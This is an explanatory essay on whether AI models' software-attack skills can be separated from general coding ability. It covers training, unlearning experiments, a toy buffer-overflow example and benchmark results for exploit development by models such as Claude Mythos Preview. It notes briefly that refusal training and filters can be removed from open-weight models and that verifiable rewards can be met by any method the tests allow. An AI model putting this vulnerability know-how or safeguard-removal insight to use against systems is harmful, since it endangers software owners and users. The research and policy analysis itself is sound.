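# Dual-use capabilities in general-purpose AI models: can the skills that enable misuse be separated from ordinary competence?

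## Background: models, training stages and the vocabulary of software security

A general-purpose AI model is trained for many tasks rather than one application. It can summarise a contract, translate a letter, write a program and find a mistake in someone else's. Some of these abilities serve both legitimate and harmful ends, and these are usually called dual-use capabilities. Software security is the clearest case, because anyone who wants to repair a flaw or break in through it must first find it. Biology is the field most often compared with it. Knowledge of how a virus spreads helps vaccine research and could also help someone make a weapon.

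Several developers say their models became skilled at attacking software through general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy, without being trained specifically for it. Judging that claim requires some knowledge of how developers build models and what an attack on software involves.

### How a general-purpose model is made

Today's models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength called a weight. A model acquires its abilities through training instead of having them written in by hand. During training, an algorithm repeatedly measures the error in the model's output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into stages, which overlap in practice.

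Developers begin by collecting and cleaning data. They delete duplicates, filter out harmful material and sometimes remove examples that contain dangerous knowledge. In the next and most expensive stage, pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next fragment of text in books, articles, web pages and a great deal of computer code. It trains on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which is good at continuing text. Continuing text well requires more than grammar, because the next line of a program is hard to predict without keeping track of what the earlier lines do.

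Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer, the answer receives a score, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score can reflect human preferences, usually through a second model trained to imitate them. It can also come from an ordinary program that checks whether the answer is right, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

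The checking program can be very simple. For mathematics it compares the model's answer with the known one, and for code it runs a set of tests. *DéjàQ* (2026), a paper on generating problems for this kind of training, gives the usual formula. The reward *r* is 1 if the answer passes the check and 0 if it fails, and training maximises the average of *r* − *βD*, where *D* measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy and *β* sets how heavily that movement is penalised. One popular algorithm samples several answers to the same problem and scores each relative to the others. Because the check covers only the result, a model that has to make a broken program pass its tests can use any method the tests allow, and the developer does not need to know the method in advance.

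Developers like such checks because, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains, a program returns the same score every time at almost no cost, while a learned reward model is an approximation with flaws that training can exploit. The checks work only for tasks with checkable results, which rules out most open-ended requests for help or advice. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), every problem in the reinforcement-learning data for the language model Mellum 2 had an unambiguous correctness check, so its developers did not need to train a reward model whose noise might obscure the training signal.

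Bengio and colleagues find that since January 2025 gains in capability have increasingly come from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use, and less from model size alone. Reasoning systems write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers build agents by surrounding a model with software, known as scaffolding, that lets it run commands, open files, browse the web and keep notes, so that it can pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. When developers speak of gains in "autonomy", they mostly mean improvements in this ability.

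### Capability, disposition and access

What a model can do, what it tends to do when asked, and what a particular user can get from it are different things, and treating them as the same causes much confusion.

Capability is the range of tasks a model can perform, and how competently it performs them under given conditions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a more exact definition from the philosophical literature, under which a system has the capability to do something if it would reliably succeed at it if it "tried". A model's refusal to do a task therefore does not show that it lacks the capability.

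A model's disposition, which researchers often call its propensity, is what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) formally distinguishes disposition from capability. More capability never lowers the chance of success at a task, whereas a disposition can be too strong or too weak. The paper gives the example of a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth most on average ($15, against $10 and $5). A reckless system picks the $500 gamble and an over-cautious one takes the $10, though either may be able to calculate these averages. In experiments, the researchers pushed six families of language models towards one extreme or the other on traits such as risk aversion. They predicted the models' results better from capability and disposition together than from either alone.

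Dispositions can also be easy to change. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), a follow-up to that work, describes moving a model along a scale from −3 to +3 with system prompts, which are standing instructions placed before the conversation. This leaves the weights, and whatever skill they hold, unchanged.

Access depends on the system around the model and on who is using it. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. A developer can add a filter that blocks certain requests before they reach the model, and can loosen it for trusted customers. Developers largely lose this control with an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. They cannot recall the weights, and users can more easily remove the safeguards and run the model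 unmonitored.

If a tester sends a hundred requests for attack code and gets nothing usable back, the model may lack the skill, it may have been trained to refuse, or a filter may have stopped the requests before they reached it. Refusal training and filters leave the skill in the weights, so this result alone doesn't show whether the skill is gone.

### A toy program with a missing length check

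Suppose a small program prints name badges at an office reception desk. It reserves space in memory for a name of sixteen characters. In the memory directly after that space, it stores whether the visitor is a member of staff, and it opens the inner door for staff.

```
name  : room for 16 characters
staff : no

copy whatever the visitor types into name
print a badge with name on it
if staff is yes, open the inner door
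```

The program is missing a line to check that the typed name fits into sixteen characters. In some programming languages, including C, it may keep copying a longer name past the end of the space reserved for it and overwrite whatever comes next in memory.

The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw that could make the software do something its owner forbids. A visitor who enters a short name like Ann will never notice it. But if a tester enters five hundred letters, the excess overwrites memory that the program needs, and the program crashes. Those letters are a proof of concept, an input that shows the vulnerability is real, but they don't give the tester unauthorized access.

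An exploit uses the vulnerability to benefit an attacker. Here it would be a name composed to replace the "no" with a "yes" while leaving the program running. Composing it takes more knowledge than causing a crash, because the attacker must know what is stored near the name in memory, how far away it is, and what else in between must stay intact. Real computers have several defences against this old technique, so turning a crash into a working exploit can take a lot of work, and many crashes never lead to one.

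As long as the program's maker does not know about the flaw, it is a zero-day vulnerability, so called because the maker has had zero days to repair it. Fuzzing is one way to find the flaw without reading the code. A tool feeds the program huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and records which ones make it crash. A fuzzer would find the overlong name almost at once. The repair is called a patch, in this case a single line that rejects any name longer than sixteen characters. Once the patch is published, however, anyone can locate the flaw by comparing the old version with the new one, and every office that has not installed the patch remains exposed.

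Trainers and examiners use capture-the-flag exercises and cyber ranges as safe places to practise and test these skills. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the organisers hide a secret piece of text, the flag, where a contestant can reach it only by solving a security problem. They might put it behind the badge program's inner door. A cyber range is a mock network of many machines. On a range, the badge program might be only the way in, and the target might be a payroll server several machines further on. Someone who can crack a single program may still fail on a range, because they must also choose a path, collect passwords along it and recover from wrong turns. Offensive skill, the ability to carry an attack through, includes both writing exploits and moving through a network.

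It helps to check which of these activities a published figure measures. Bengio and colleagues mention a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities present in real software. That figure measures the share of flaws the agent found, not the share it could have exploited or how far into a network it would have got.

The exercises are also very well suited to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, because a grading program can detect a crash as easily as a failed software test and can instantly compare a submitted flag with the correct one. A developer who adds them to the training mix to raise security performance is doing cyber-specific training. However, the boundary between this and ordinary programming training is blurred, because the badge program's missing check is also a plain bug. A model that practises ordinary programming will meet many tests that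 give a program an input of the wrong length and require the program to handle it.

### Where the phrase "dual use" comes from

The term "dual-use" comes from export control, which is concerned with things that can cross a border. During the Cold War, the Western allies coordinated their restrictions on trade with the Soviet bloc through a committee founded in 1949, whose lists covered arms, nuclear materials and technologies with both civil and military uses. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, has "Dual-Use Goods and Technologies" in its full title. United States export rules, quoted in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023), describe a dual-use item as one that has civil applications as well as military, terrorist or weapons-related ones.

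Biologists gave the phrase "dual use" a second meaning. According to *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2015), the US National Research Council's 2004 report *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* introduced the term "dual use dilemma" for beneficial life-sciences research whose results somebody could misuse to cause harm. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* (2014) treats the 2004 report as a departure from earlier policy because its concern was the research itself, rather than the spread of materials and technologies. Two lines of influenza research soon raised this concern. In 2005 scientists reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus, and in 2012 two groups described how they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass through the air between mammals. Both lines of work had a public-health justification, but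 critics doubted whether the benefit was worth the danger.

After a decade, the microbiologists Imperiale and Casadevall concluded that the new concept had failed in its purpose of clearly identifying which research needed extra scrutiny. Part of the problem is that "dual use" is a broad term. Grinbaum and Adomaitis observe that if it means only that a thing can serve good or bad purposes, it includes kitchen knives, and it would be very strange to hold a knife's manufacturer responsible for a stabbing. They suggest narrowing the term by requiring a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm.

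In 2018, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage and colleagues) applied the term "dual use" to AI in both its military sense and its more general sense of having beneficial and harmful ends. It also cited, as a warning, the difficulty governments had in regulating encryption and network security tools through export controls. In 2023, Grinbaum and Adomaitis proposed that research on language models should come under the rules devised for biology. The same year, US Executive Order 14110, since revoked, described "dual-use foundation models" as those that perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), which proposes an early-warning system, borrowed that description because there was no standard definition. *Evolution of Different Dual-use Concepts in International and National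 Law* (2014) surveys the competing legal concepts.

The term "dual-use" was applied first to goods, then to research, and now to abilities. An export officer can hold back a machine tool and a journal can hold back a paper, but an ability in a general-purpose model sits in the same weights as everything else the model does. This raises the technical question of whether the skills that let a model complete an attack can be separated from those that let it read, write and repair software. If they can't, there is also the question of who is responsible for them.

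## Four meanings of "cannot be separated"

Someone who says that attack skills "cannot be separated" from ordinary competence at code may be making any of four claims:

- Task overlap: doing the useful task already includes doing the harmful one, no matter who does it.
- Training transfer: training a model on the useful task makes it better at the harmful one.
- Shared internals: both abilities depend on the same parts of the network, so removing one damages the other.
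- Costly separation: a developer can pull the two abilities apart, but only at a high price or in a way that someone else can easily undo.

Any of these can be true while the others are false. A fuzzer shows task overlap alone, since it has no training and no weights, yet the crashing input it finds is useful both to the person repairing the program and to the person attacking it. Training transfer doesn't require overlapping tasks. Practice at writing sorting routines may make a model a better attacker, even though writing them isn't an attack. Transfer doesn't imply shared internals either. Latin makes Italian easier to learn, but a person who later forgets their Italian still knows Latin. Two abilities can also depend on the same weights but require different changes to them, so that training on one makes the other worse. Finally, separation can be easy to undo even when none of the other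 three claims holds. A developer might suppress a handful of chemical recipes without harming anything else in the model, and a little further training might bring them back.

Each claim leaves the developer with different options. If the tasks themselves overlap, the developer can only control who gets the answers. If training transfers, the model will acquire the skill even if the developer doesn't intend it, but the developer can still try to remove it afterwards. If the skill shares internals with ordinary competence, removing it would harm the product. If separation is possible but expensive, the outcome depends on the budget and on who can access the weights.

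### Repairing and attacking the badge program

Suppose two people are looking at the reception desk's badge program. One maintains it and the other wants to get through the inner door.

The maintainer and the intruder both start by reading the code to learn how the program lays out its memory. Then they trace the untrusted input, meaning any data that a stranger controls, which here is the typed name. They follow it from the keyboard to the instruction that copies it into memory and find that nothing checks its length. Next they look for an input that breaks an assumption, in this case that no name is longer than sixteen characters. A longer name crashes the program, which confirms the flaw. Up to this point, records of their work would look much the same.

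After the crash, they have different problems. The maintainer has to decide whether the program should reject a visitor's real twenty-letter name, shorten it or reserve more room for it. The same mistake may occur elsewhere, for instance in the field for the visitor's company. After writing the repair, the maintainer must check that badges still print and install the new version at every reception desk.

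The intruder can ignore all of this, but has to get past the computer's memory protections, some of which stop a program as soon as they detect damage. If one flaw isn't enough, the intruder must find another and chain the two together. The attack also has to be reliable, because a badge machine that crashes on the first attempt will attract attention. Finally, the intruder has to act on the target, which might mean walking through the door or moving from the badge machine to the payroll server.

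Repair has its own difficulties, which people who think of it as the easy half of the work tend to overlook. *CWE-bench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can fix vulnerabilities, points out that a successful attack is easy to confirm, because the attacker has the flag or the program has crashed. A successful patch is harder to confirm. A patch can block the one known input and leave variations of it open, or it can secure the program by disabling the feature altogether, like a badge program that refuses every name. A patch therefore passes in *CWE-bench* only if it satisfies both a security check and a check that the software still works.

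The two people's tasks therefore overlap heavily while they are finding the flaw and much less once they start using what they have found. The later steps can still draw on similar skills. For example, finding another flaw to get around a protection takes more of the same reading, tracing and searching for broken assumptions. Because different tasks can rely on similar skills, task overlap and training transfer need separate tests.

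### Analysis, proof of concept and exploit

*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) grades requests for help with security on three levels, which can help locate where the two people diverge. The lowest level is security analysis, which explains what the flaw is, where it is and what causes it. The next two are the proof of concept and the exploit. The paper's example is a flaw, listed in 2016, in the programming language PHP. The analysis describes faulty error handling in one function, the proof of concept makes PHP crash, and a public exploit gives the attacker remote control of a server.

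Nearly all defenders need analysis. A maintainer can't add a missing length check without knowing it is missing, and someone reviewing a colleague's code is doing analysis whether or not they call it security work.

Many defenders also need proofs of concept. The maintainers of a popular program may receive more reports of flaws than they can investigate, and some of the reports will be wrong. An input that crashes the program confirms in seconds that a flaw is real. After the repair, maintainers can use the same input to check that the flaw is gone and that later changes haven't brought it back. Most maintainers don't need to go on to build a working attack, because the repair is needed either way. The badge program, for example, needs its length check even if no name could open the door.

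Fewer defenders need a working exploit, but those who do have good reasons. A security team with three hundred known flaws and time to repair thirty wants to know which ones an attacker could use. Engineers who design memory protections need to test whether an exploit can get past them. Some software makers dismiss a report of a flaw until someone shows them the consequences.

The line between a proof of concept and an exploit is not always clear. Crashing the badge machine with an overlong name is far from getting it to open the door. But suppose a different flaw let visitors type commands that the machine would then run. The natural way to prove the flaw exists is to have the machine run a harmless command, and replacing it with a harmful one takes no skill, so the proof of concept is practically the exploit. Saebo and colleagues add that public collections of such code often use the two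 terms inconsistently, so a label alone is a poor guide to how dangerous a file is.

A model can also lack the most advanced skills. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a joint British and American government assessment from July 2026 that compared the open-weight model Kimi K3 with leading closed models. The testers counted how often each model achieved arbitrary code execution, which means making the target run any code the attacker chooses. Kimi K3 achieved it on none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models averaged 20. The testers had switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards, so their figure reflects skill rather than willingness. The result shows that strong general-purpose models don't automatically learn to write exploits, but it doesn't show that anyone can remove the skill from a model that has it, because Kimi K3 may simply be at an earlier stage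 of the same development.

### Hard cases for task overlap

A repair can reveal the flaw it removes, as with the badge program's one-line patch. The maintainer can refuse to explain the update, but anyone can still compare the two versions. *PoCEvolve* (2026) describes a system that generates proofs of concept from the code change alone, and an empirical study in the same paper found that the change is often the only information available in practice.

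Compiled programs, which contain machine instructions instead of the code programmers write, reveal less. In *Patch2Vuln*, David and Gervais (2026) gave an AI agent the old and new compiled versions of 25 software packages for Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux. The agent had no web access, security notice or source code. Twenty of the updates repaired security flaws and five were controls. Among the 20 security updates, the agent located a function that the repair had changed in 10 and named the right kind of flaw in 11. It reported no vulnerability in any of the controls. In six of the security cases, the comparison software had left the relevant function out of the model's input, so better tools would probably improve the result.

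The agent never produced a crash, however. David and Gervais had restricted it to a few safe kinds of test, so this doesn't show what an unrestricted attacker could do. They also cite earlier research in which comparing the two versions was sometimes enough to generate a working exploit automatically. Still, a published patch mostly gives attackers the analysis, and they must do the remaining work of building an exploit themselves. A developer cannot fix this problem by training the model differently, because the information is in the patch. The harm depends largely on how quickly people install the update.

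Penetration testing is the clearest case of complete overlap. A company hires testers to break into its own systems and report how far they got. The testers carry out every stage of a break-in and usually go on to move through the network. They need every skill a criminal needs, except perhaps staying hidden. Unlike a criminal, they have a signed contract, an agreed list of machines and a rule about when to stop, but none of these is visible in the code a model examines.

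In malware analysis, by contrast, the useful task doesn't contain the harmful one. Analysts take hostile programs apart to learn what they do and how to recognise them, then produce a description and a detection rule, not new malware. Training transfer is the more plausible worry, because anyone who has taken a hundred hostile programs apart has a fair idea of how to build one. Transfer also makes it awkward to exclude the material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the language model's developers kept malware source code, collections of exploits and descriptions of attackers' working methods out of its training data, but a malware analyst's assistant would have learned a good deal from that source code.

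Defenders and attackers often examine the same kinds of code, so a model that scanned source code but declined to scan compiled programs would not reliably help the badge program's maintainer and hinder the stranger. The owner of a program usually has the source code, and an outsider often has only the compiled version, but anyone can read the source code of open-source software, including people who intend to attack it. Many defenders also have only the compiled version. A hospital may want to check the software inside a scanner it has bought, and an administrator may want to know what last night's update changed. Reading compiled code takes extra skill, and a developer might manage to weaken only that skill in a model, but the hospital and the administrator would then lose the model's help along with the attackers.

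*A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) classifies 60 of the 113 security applications it examined as directly offensive or broadly dual-use, and describes the field as a "shared capability space". The count is weaker evidence for task overlap than it looks, because it combines tools built for attack with defensive tools that an attacker could borrow.

Task overlap is a claim about particular tasks, so a single example can refute it for a given task. Rewriting the badge program in a language that automatically checks every length removes the flaw without anyone having found it. Comparing the old and new versions also reveals less, because too much has changed for the comparison to point to one line. Where the answer is less obvious, a researcher can give the finished defensive work to someone attempting the attack and measure how much effort it saves, as Saebo and colleagues did with proofs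 of concept. If it saves none, the useful task didn't include the harmful one.

### Whether training carries over

Testing for training transfer requires two models that differ only in that one has had extra practice at the useful task. If the extra practice also raises the score on the harmful task, training has transferred. The result may differ from rung to rung. Practice at ordinary debugging could easily improve a model's analysis of flaws without improving its exploits. Someone who measured only the analysis would overstate the transfer.

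*Feyospace-v1* (2026), a report on training models for security work, compares versions of the same models with different post-training. It reports that further training on code "does not reliably transfer" to capture-the-flag exercises. Performance on the exercises changed by anything from a substantial loss to a clear improvement, depending on whether the training examples taught the kind of reasoning the exercises required. This counts against the simplest version of the claim, in which any gain in coding ability brings a gain in attack ability. It is consistent with a weaker version, in which coding practice improves attack ability when it teaches the right kind of reasoning.

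Beam is some evidence in the other direction. Its developers left operational attack material out of the training data and trained the model to refuse harmful security requests. They then tested it on 50 capture-the-flag challenges and judged its offensive ability "competent but clearly bounded". Some of that ability seems to have come from sources other than the excluded material. But a filter on that scale is likely to miss some material, and without a second Beam trained on the unfiltered data, nobody can say how much skill the exclusion prevented.

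Both results are consistent with the view in Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) that security tasks require specialised knowledge as well as general reasoning, coding and tool use. If so, general training supplies part of what an attacker needs, and how much it helps a model depends on how much specialised knowledge the task requires. Training transfer would be false as a general claim if extra coding practice kept raising ordinary coding scores across many models while exploit scores stayed flat.

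### Shared internals and selectivity

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses a chosen body of knowledge or skill. If two abilities share the same internals, unlearning one should damage the other. To say how badly, researchers need a measure of selectivity, which is how much of the target capability a method removes for each unit of wanted capability it costs:

*S* = (*T* before − *T* after) / (*W* before − *W* after)

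*T* is the score on the capability the developer wants to remove, such as writing exploits. *W* is the score on a capability the developer wants to keep, such as ordinary debugging. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Invented method | Exploit tasks solved | Debugging tasks solved | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% → 15% | 80% → 77% | 45 / 3 = 15 |
| B | 60% → 15% | 80% → 50% | 45 / 30 = 1.5 |
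| C | 60% → 54% | 80% → 79.8% | 6 / 0.2 = 30 |

Methods A and B remove the same amount of offensive skill, but B also ruins the debugging assistant. Method C has the best ratio but is close to useless because it leaves nearly all of the offensive skill in place. A selectivity figure should therefore be reported with the amount of skill removed. If the wanted score doesn't fall at all, the ratio has no finite value, and it is better to report the two scores.

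The choice of *W* can also make a method look more selective than it is. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a way of steering a model's internal signals away from a chosen subject while the model runs. Accuracy on WMDP-Cyber, a multiple-choice test of hazardous security knowledge, fell from 43.10% to 26.47%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell from 58.90% to 58.05%. The formula gives a selectivity of about 20, but most of MMLU has nothing to do with computers, so the exam could easily miss damage to closely related skills. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports a more demanding check of a different method, which also included harmless questions about computing and found little loss on them.

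Both results concern quiz answers. A model that can no longer pick the right answer about an attack technique may still read the badge program and notice what is stored next to the name. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish knowledge, which can be fairly localised, from capabilities, which arise when many pieces of knowledge work together. They warn that a model might rebuild security exploits by combining basic programming concepts. They also note that unlearning could hurt defenders, since a model without a detailed understanding of vulnerabilities may fail to recognise and avoid similar ones in new code. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) also questions the assumption that a developer can cleanly target a dual-use topic.

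For some time, the evidence that sharing causes the damage was indirect. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) reported that every method tested did worse when the material to forget and the material to keep were more entangled, meaning that the model represented them in more similar ways. But the study varied entanglement by choosing different material, so other differences in the material might have caused the result.

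Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, kept the material fixed and varied the model. They trained six small language models, each with 254 million weights, on English Wikipedia. For a share of the training steps, ranging from none to all across the six models, they let biology articles change only a small reserved group of weights. The larger the share, the more distinct biology became from everything else inside the model. They then applied three standard unlearning methods to each model, none of which used information about how the model had been trained.

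Under two of the methods, the most disentangled models lost about a quarter as much other knowledge as the most entangled one for the same loss of biology, so their selectivity was about four times higher. Under the third method it was about 1.3 times higher, with overlapping margins of error. The models are tiny by current standards, the subject is biology, and the experiment measured how well the models predicted text rather than what they could do. Wybitul and colleagues also acknowledge that changing the training procedure may have altered more than entanglement. Still, the experiment suggests that shared internals are a matter of degree, which a developer can influence during training.

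Overlap inside the network doesn't always prevent removal, either. Earlier research had found that coding and mathematics activate some of the same neurons. *Reveal and Release* (2025) describes an experiment that removed a model's coding ability while protecting its mathematics. The model's score on a set of short programming problems fell to zero, but it could still solve mathematical word problems. The researchers had used the same type of word problem to protect the mathematics, so the result is weaker evidence about mathematics in general.

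To refute the claim of shared internals in the security case, a researcher would have to produce a model that can no longer develop exploits on realistic tasks but still debugs, reviews and patches the same kind of software as well as before. None of these experiments attempted that. Separating exploit development from debugging is likely to be harder than separating coding from word problems, because exploit development and debugging start with the same steps.

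### What separation costs and how long it lasts

A method can be highly selective when tested and still be a poor safeguard, because a little further training may bring the removed capability back. This is called relearning, and the amount of training it requires is a useful measure alongside selectivity.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduced the reserved-weights technique that Wybitul and colleagues later adapted. In the original version, the developer deletes the reserved weights, and the biology knowledge stored in them, after training. Shilov and colleagues then trained the model on biology again to see how quickly it recovered. It needed 92 million tokens (fragments of text) to match a normally trained model. A model treated with RMU, a common unlearning method applied after training, needed 13 million. Going by the proportions that Wybitul and colleagues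 give, the biology articles in English Wikipedia come to roughly 137 million tokens. Undoing RMU therefore took less than a tenth as much text as the original biology training data, and undoing the reserved-weights method took about two thirds as much.

The more durable method has a larger drawback at the outset, since it slowed the model's learning of general knowledge by 6%. Data filtering, which leaves chosen material out of the training data, lasts about as long. A model that had never seen the biology articles needed 85 million tokens to catch up. But somebody has to sort the data. Shilov and colleagues cite a filter that catches 98% of hazardous biology material. Only 44% of what it flags is hazardous, and using it means discarding more than 8% of the training data.

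Costly separation is the most modest of the four claims, and evidence could refute it in two ways. Separation would be easier than claimed if some method were easy to apply, selective and hard to reverse, and it would be impossible if every method failed regardless of the resources used. The answer may also differ between models, because relearning a removed skill requires training the model further. Anyone who downloads open weights can do this, but a customer who only sends questions to a closed model cannot. A removal that would last an afternoon in an open-weight model might therefore last for years in a closed one.

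## The argument that offensive skill is a byproduct of general competence

In April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, but gave access only to selected partners because the model was so good at attacking software. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model to have this skill. They described it as "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy", and wrote that the same improvements make the model better at both patching and exploiting vulnerabilities.

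The best-known version of the byproduct claim holds that offensive skill arises from improvements in general capability, without cyber-specific training. It concerns whether general training carries over to offensive tasks, not whether the two kinds of skill share mechanisms inside the model.

Spelled out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Security work consists of general skills, such as reading code, reasoning about it and persisting through a long task.
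2. Developers improve those skills for ordinary reasons, above all to sell better programming assistants.
3. They did no cyber-specific training.
4. Offensive skill rose all the same.
5. So offensive skill is a byproduct of the general gains.

Most of the disagreement is about what a company trained its model on. Outsiders can't easily check this, though they can measure whether offensive skill rose.

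### How far offensive skill rose

Anthropic's most striking results come from tests on the web browser Firefox. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found a set of vulnerabilities in the part of Firefox 147 that runs JavaScript, the programs embedded in web pages. To measure exploit development separately from discovery, Carlini and colleagues tested how often models could turn these known flaws into working exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and partially succeeded another 29 times by gaining control of the processor's registers. Carlini and colleagues don't report how many attempts Mythos Preview made, so the two models' success rates can't be compared. The target was also a test version of one browser component, without the sandbox that normally confines it, so a successful exploit would not have been enough to take over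 a user's computer.

Their other test used about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, a programme that runs fuzzers on important public software. The models had one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points. Anthropic graded the worst crash the models caused on a five-tier scale, from a basic crash (tier 1) to one that gives the attacker full control over which instructions the program runs next (tier 5).

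| Severity of crash | Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, each | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 and 2 | 150 to 175 at tier 1, about 100 at tier 2 | 595 |
| Tiers 3 and 4 | 1 | a handful |
| Tier 5 | 0 | 10 |

Mythos Preview caused a little more than twice as many mild crashes as the older models, but it was the only one to reach the highest severity level. It did so in only ten of 7,000 runs, but all ten were in fully patched software.

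Two academic benchmarks show a similar pattern. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 repaired flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser. All the models could trigger the flaws. Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution on 21 of them, and no other model did so on any with the same tools. On ExploitGym, which has 898 repaired flaws in several kinds of software, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases and Opus 4.6 in 15. Anthropic ran the trials of its own models on both benchmarks, though the makers of ExploitBench verified the results on theirs.

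The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, provides evidence from outside the company. According to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model solved 73% of AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a 32-step attack on a company network and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The range had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

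Real defences did stop the model in some cases. Carlini and colleagues report that it found many flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, that an attacker could trigger from another machine, but after several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any of them remotely. It did write exploits that let someone with an ordinary user account on a Linux machine take full control of that machine.

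*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research organisation Epoch AI, found that Mythos Preview was a clear jump in exploit development but an uncertain one in finding flaws. Reports of serious vulnerabilities at 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a heavily checked tool for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the AI tools the project had already used.

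The fourth premise is therefore well supported for exploit development, and this is the rise that the byproduct claim most needs to explain.

### How much of an attack is general skill

Mythos Preview looks for security flaws much as programmers track down ordinary bugs. Carlini and colleagues ran it in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with a short prompt asking it to find a vulnerability. The model reads the code, guesses where a flaw might be, runs the program to test the guess, and uses a debugger when it needs to see more. The user didn't have to supply expertise. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to look for serious flaws overnight and had a complete, working exploit in the morning.

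Some of the flaws are also simple. The operating system FreeBSD contained a version of the badge program's mistake for 17 years. Its file-sharing service copied data from the network into a space with 96 bytes left, after a check that allowed up to 400. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort gave the faulty function to eight small or cheap models, and all eight detected the problem, including one that uses only 3.6 billion of its weights at a time. Fort's company, AISLE, sells a competing security product, so he has an interest in showing that customers don't need Mythos, though he did publish the transcripts.

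His result supports the first premise as it applies to analysis, because it suggests that recognising a missing length check takes no exceptional ability. But the test was much easier than the one Mythos Preview faced. Commenters in the online discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* objected that Fort had isolated the relevant code, so the models did not have to search for it. The models also raised many false alarms. Fort showed six models the faulty and repaired versions of the function three times each. They reported a flaw in all 18 tests of the faulty version, but also in 12 of the 18 tests of the repaired one.

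Fort then tried to answer these objections in *System Over Model*, which describes a simple scanner that has a cheap model write notes on each file, look for flaws and review its own findings several times. Given the whole 1,653-line file, six models found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and raised one false alarm in 18 runs on the repaired version. Fort also scanned about 35,000 files of the FreeBSD kernel with a very small model. Hundreds of findings survived the automatic review, and he examined the 30 or 40 most promising with coding assistants. Some were real bugs, and a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed at least one of them.

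This is better evidence that small models can find flaws without being told where to look, though the prompts, written by people, included examples of common mistakes and so supplied some of the security knowledge. clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested* describes a less encouraging independent attempt to repeat the FreeBSD find, which ran the scanner on about 50 files with two open-weight models. At first both models seemed to have missed the flaw. A second run found it, but with so many false alarms that a reader could easily have overlooked it.

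None of the models Fort tested built a working exploit. They could explain why the FreeBSD flaw was dangerous and which general technique an attacker would use, but Fort did not give them the tools to try it. He suggests that Mythos-class models stand out when an attack must fit within tight limits and the attacker must invent a way to deliver it. His results therefore explain little of the rise on Firefox and ExploitBench.

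Fort's results also raise a problem for the idea that security skill simply follows general ability. Several small models correctly assessed a short piece of harmless code that looks vulnerable, while many larger and more expensive ones, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, did not. Qwen3 32B, a mid-sized open-weight model, rated the FreeBSD flaw accurately but wrongly classified faulty code from another operating system, OpenBSD, as safe. If one general ability determined every security skill, the same models should perform best on every test. However, Fort ran only a few tests of single functions, so chance could explain some of the differences in ranking.

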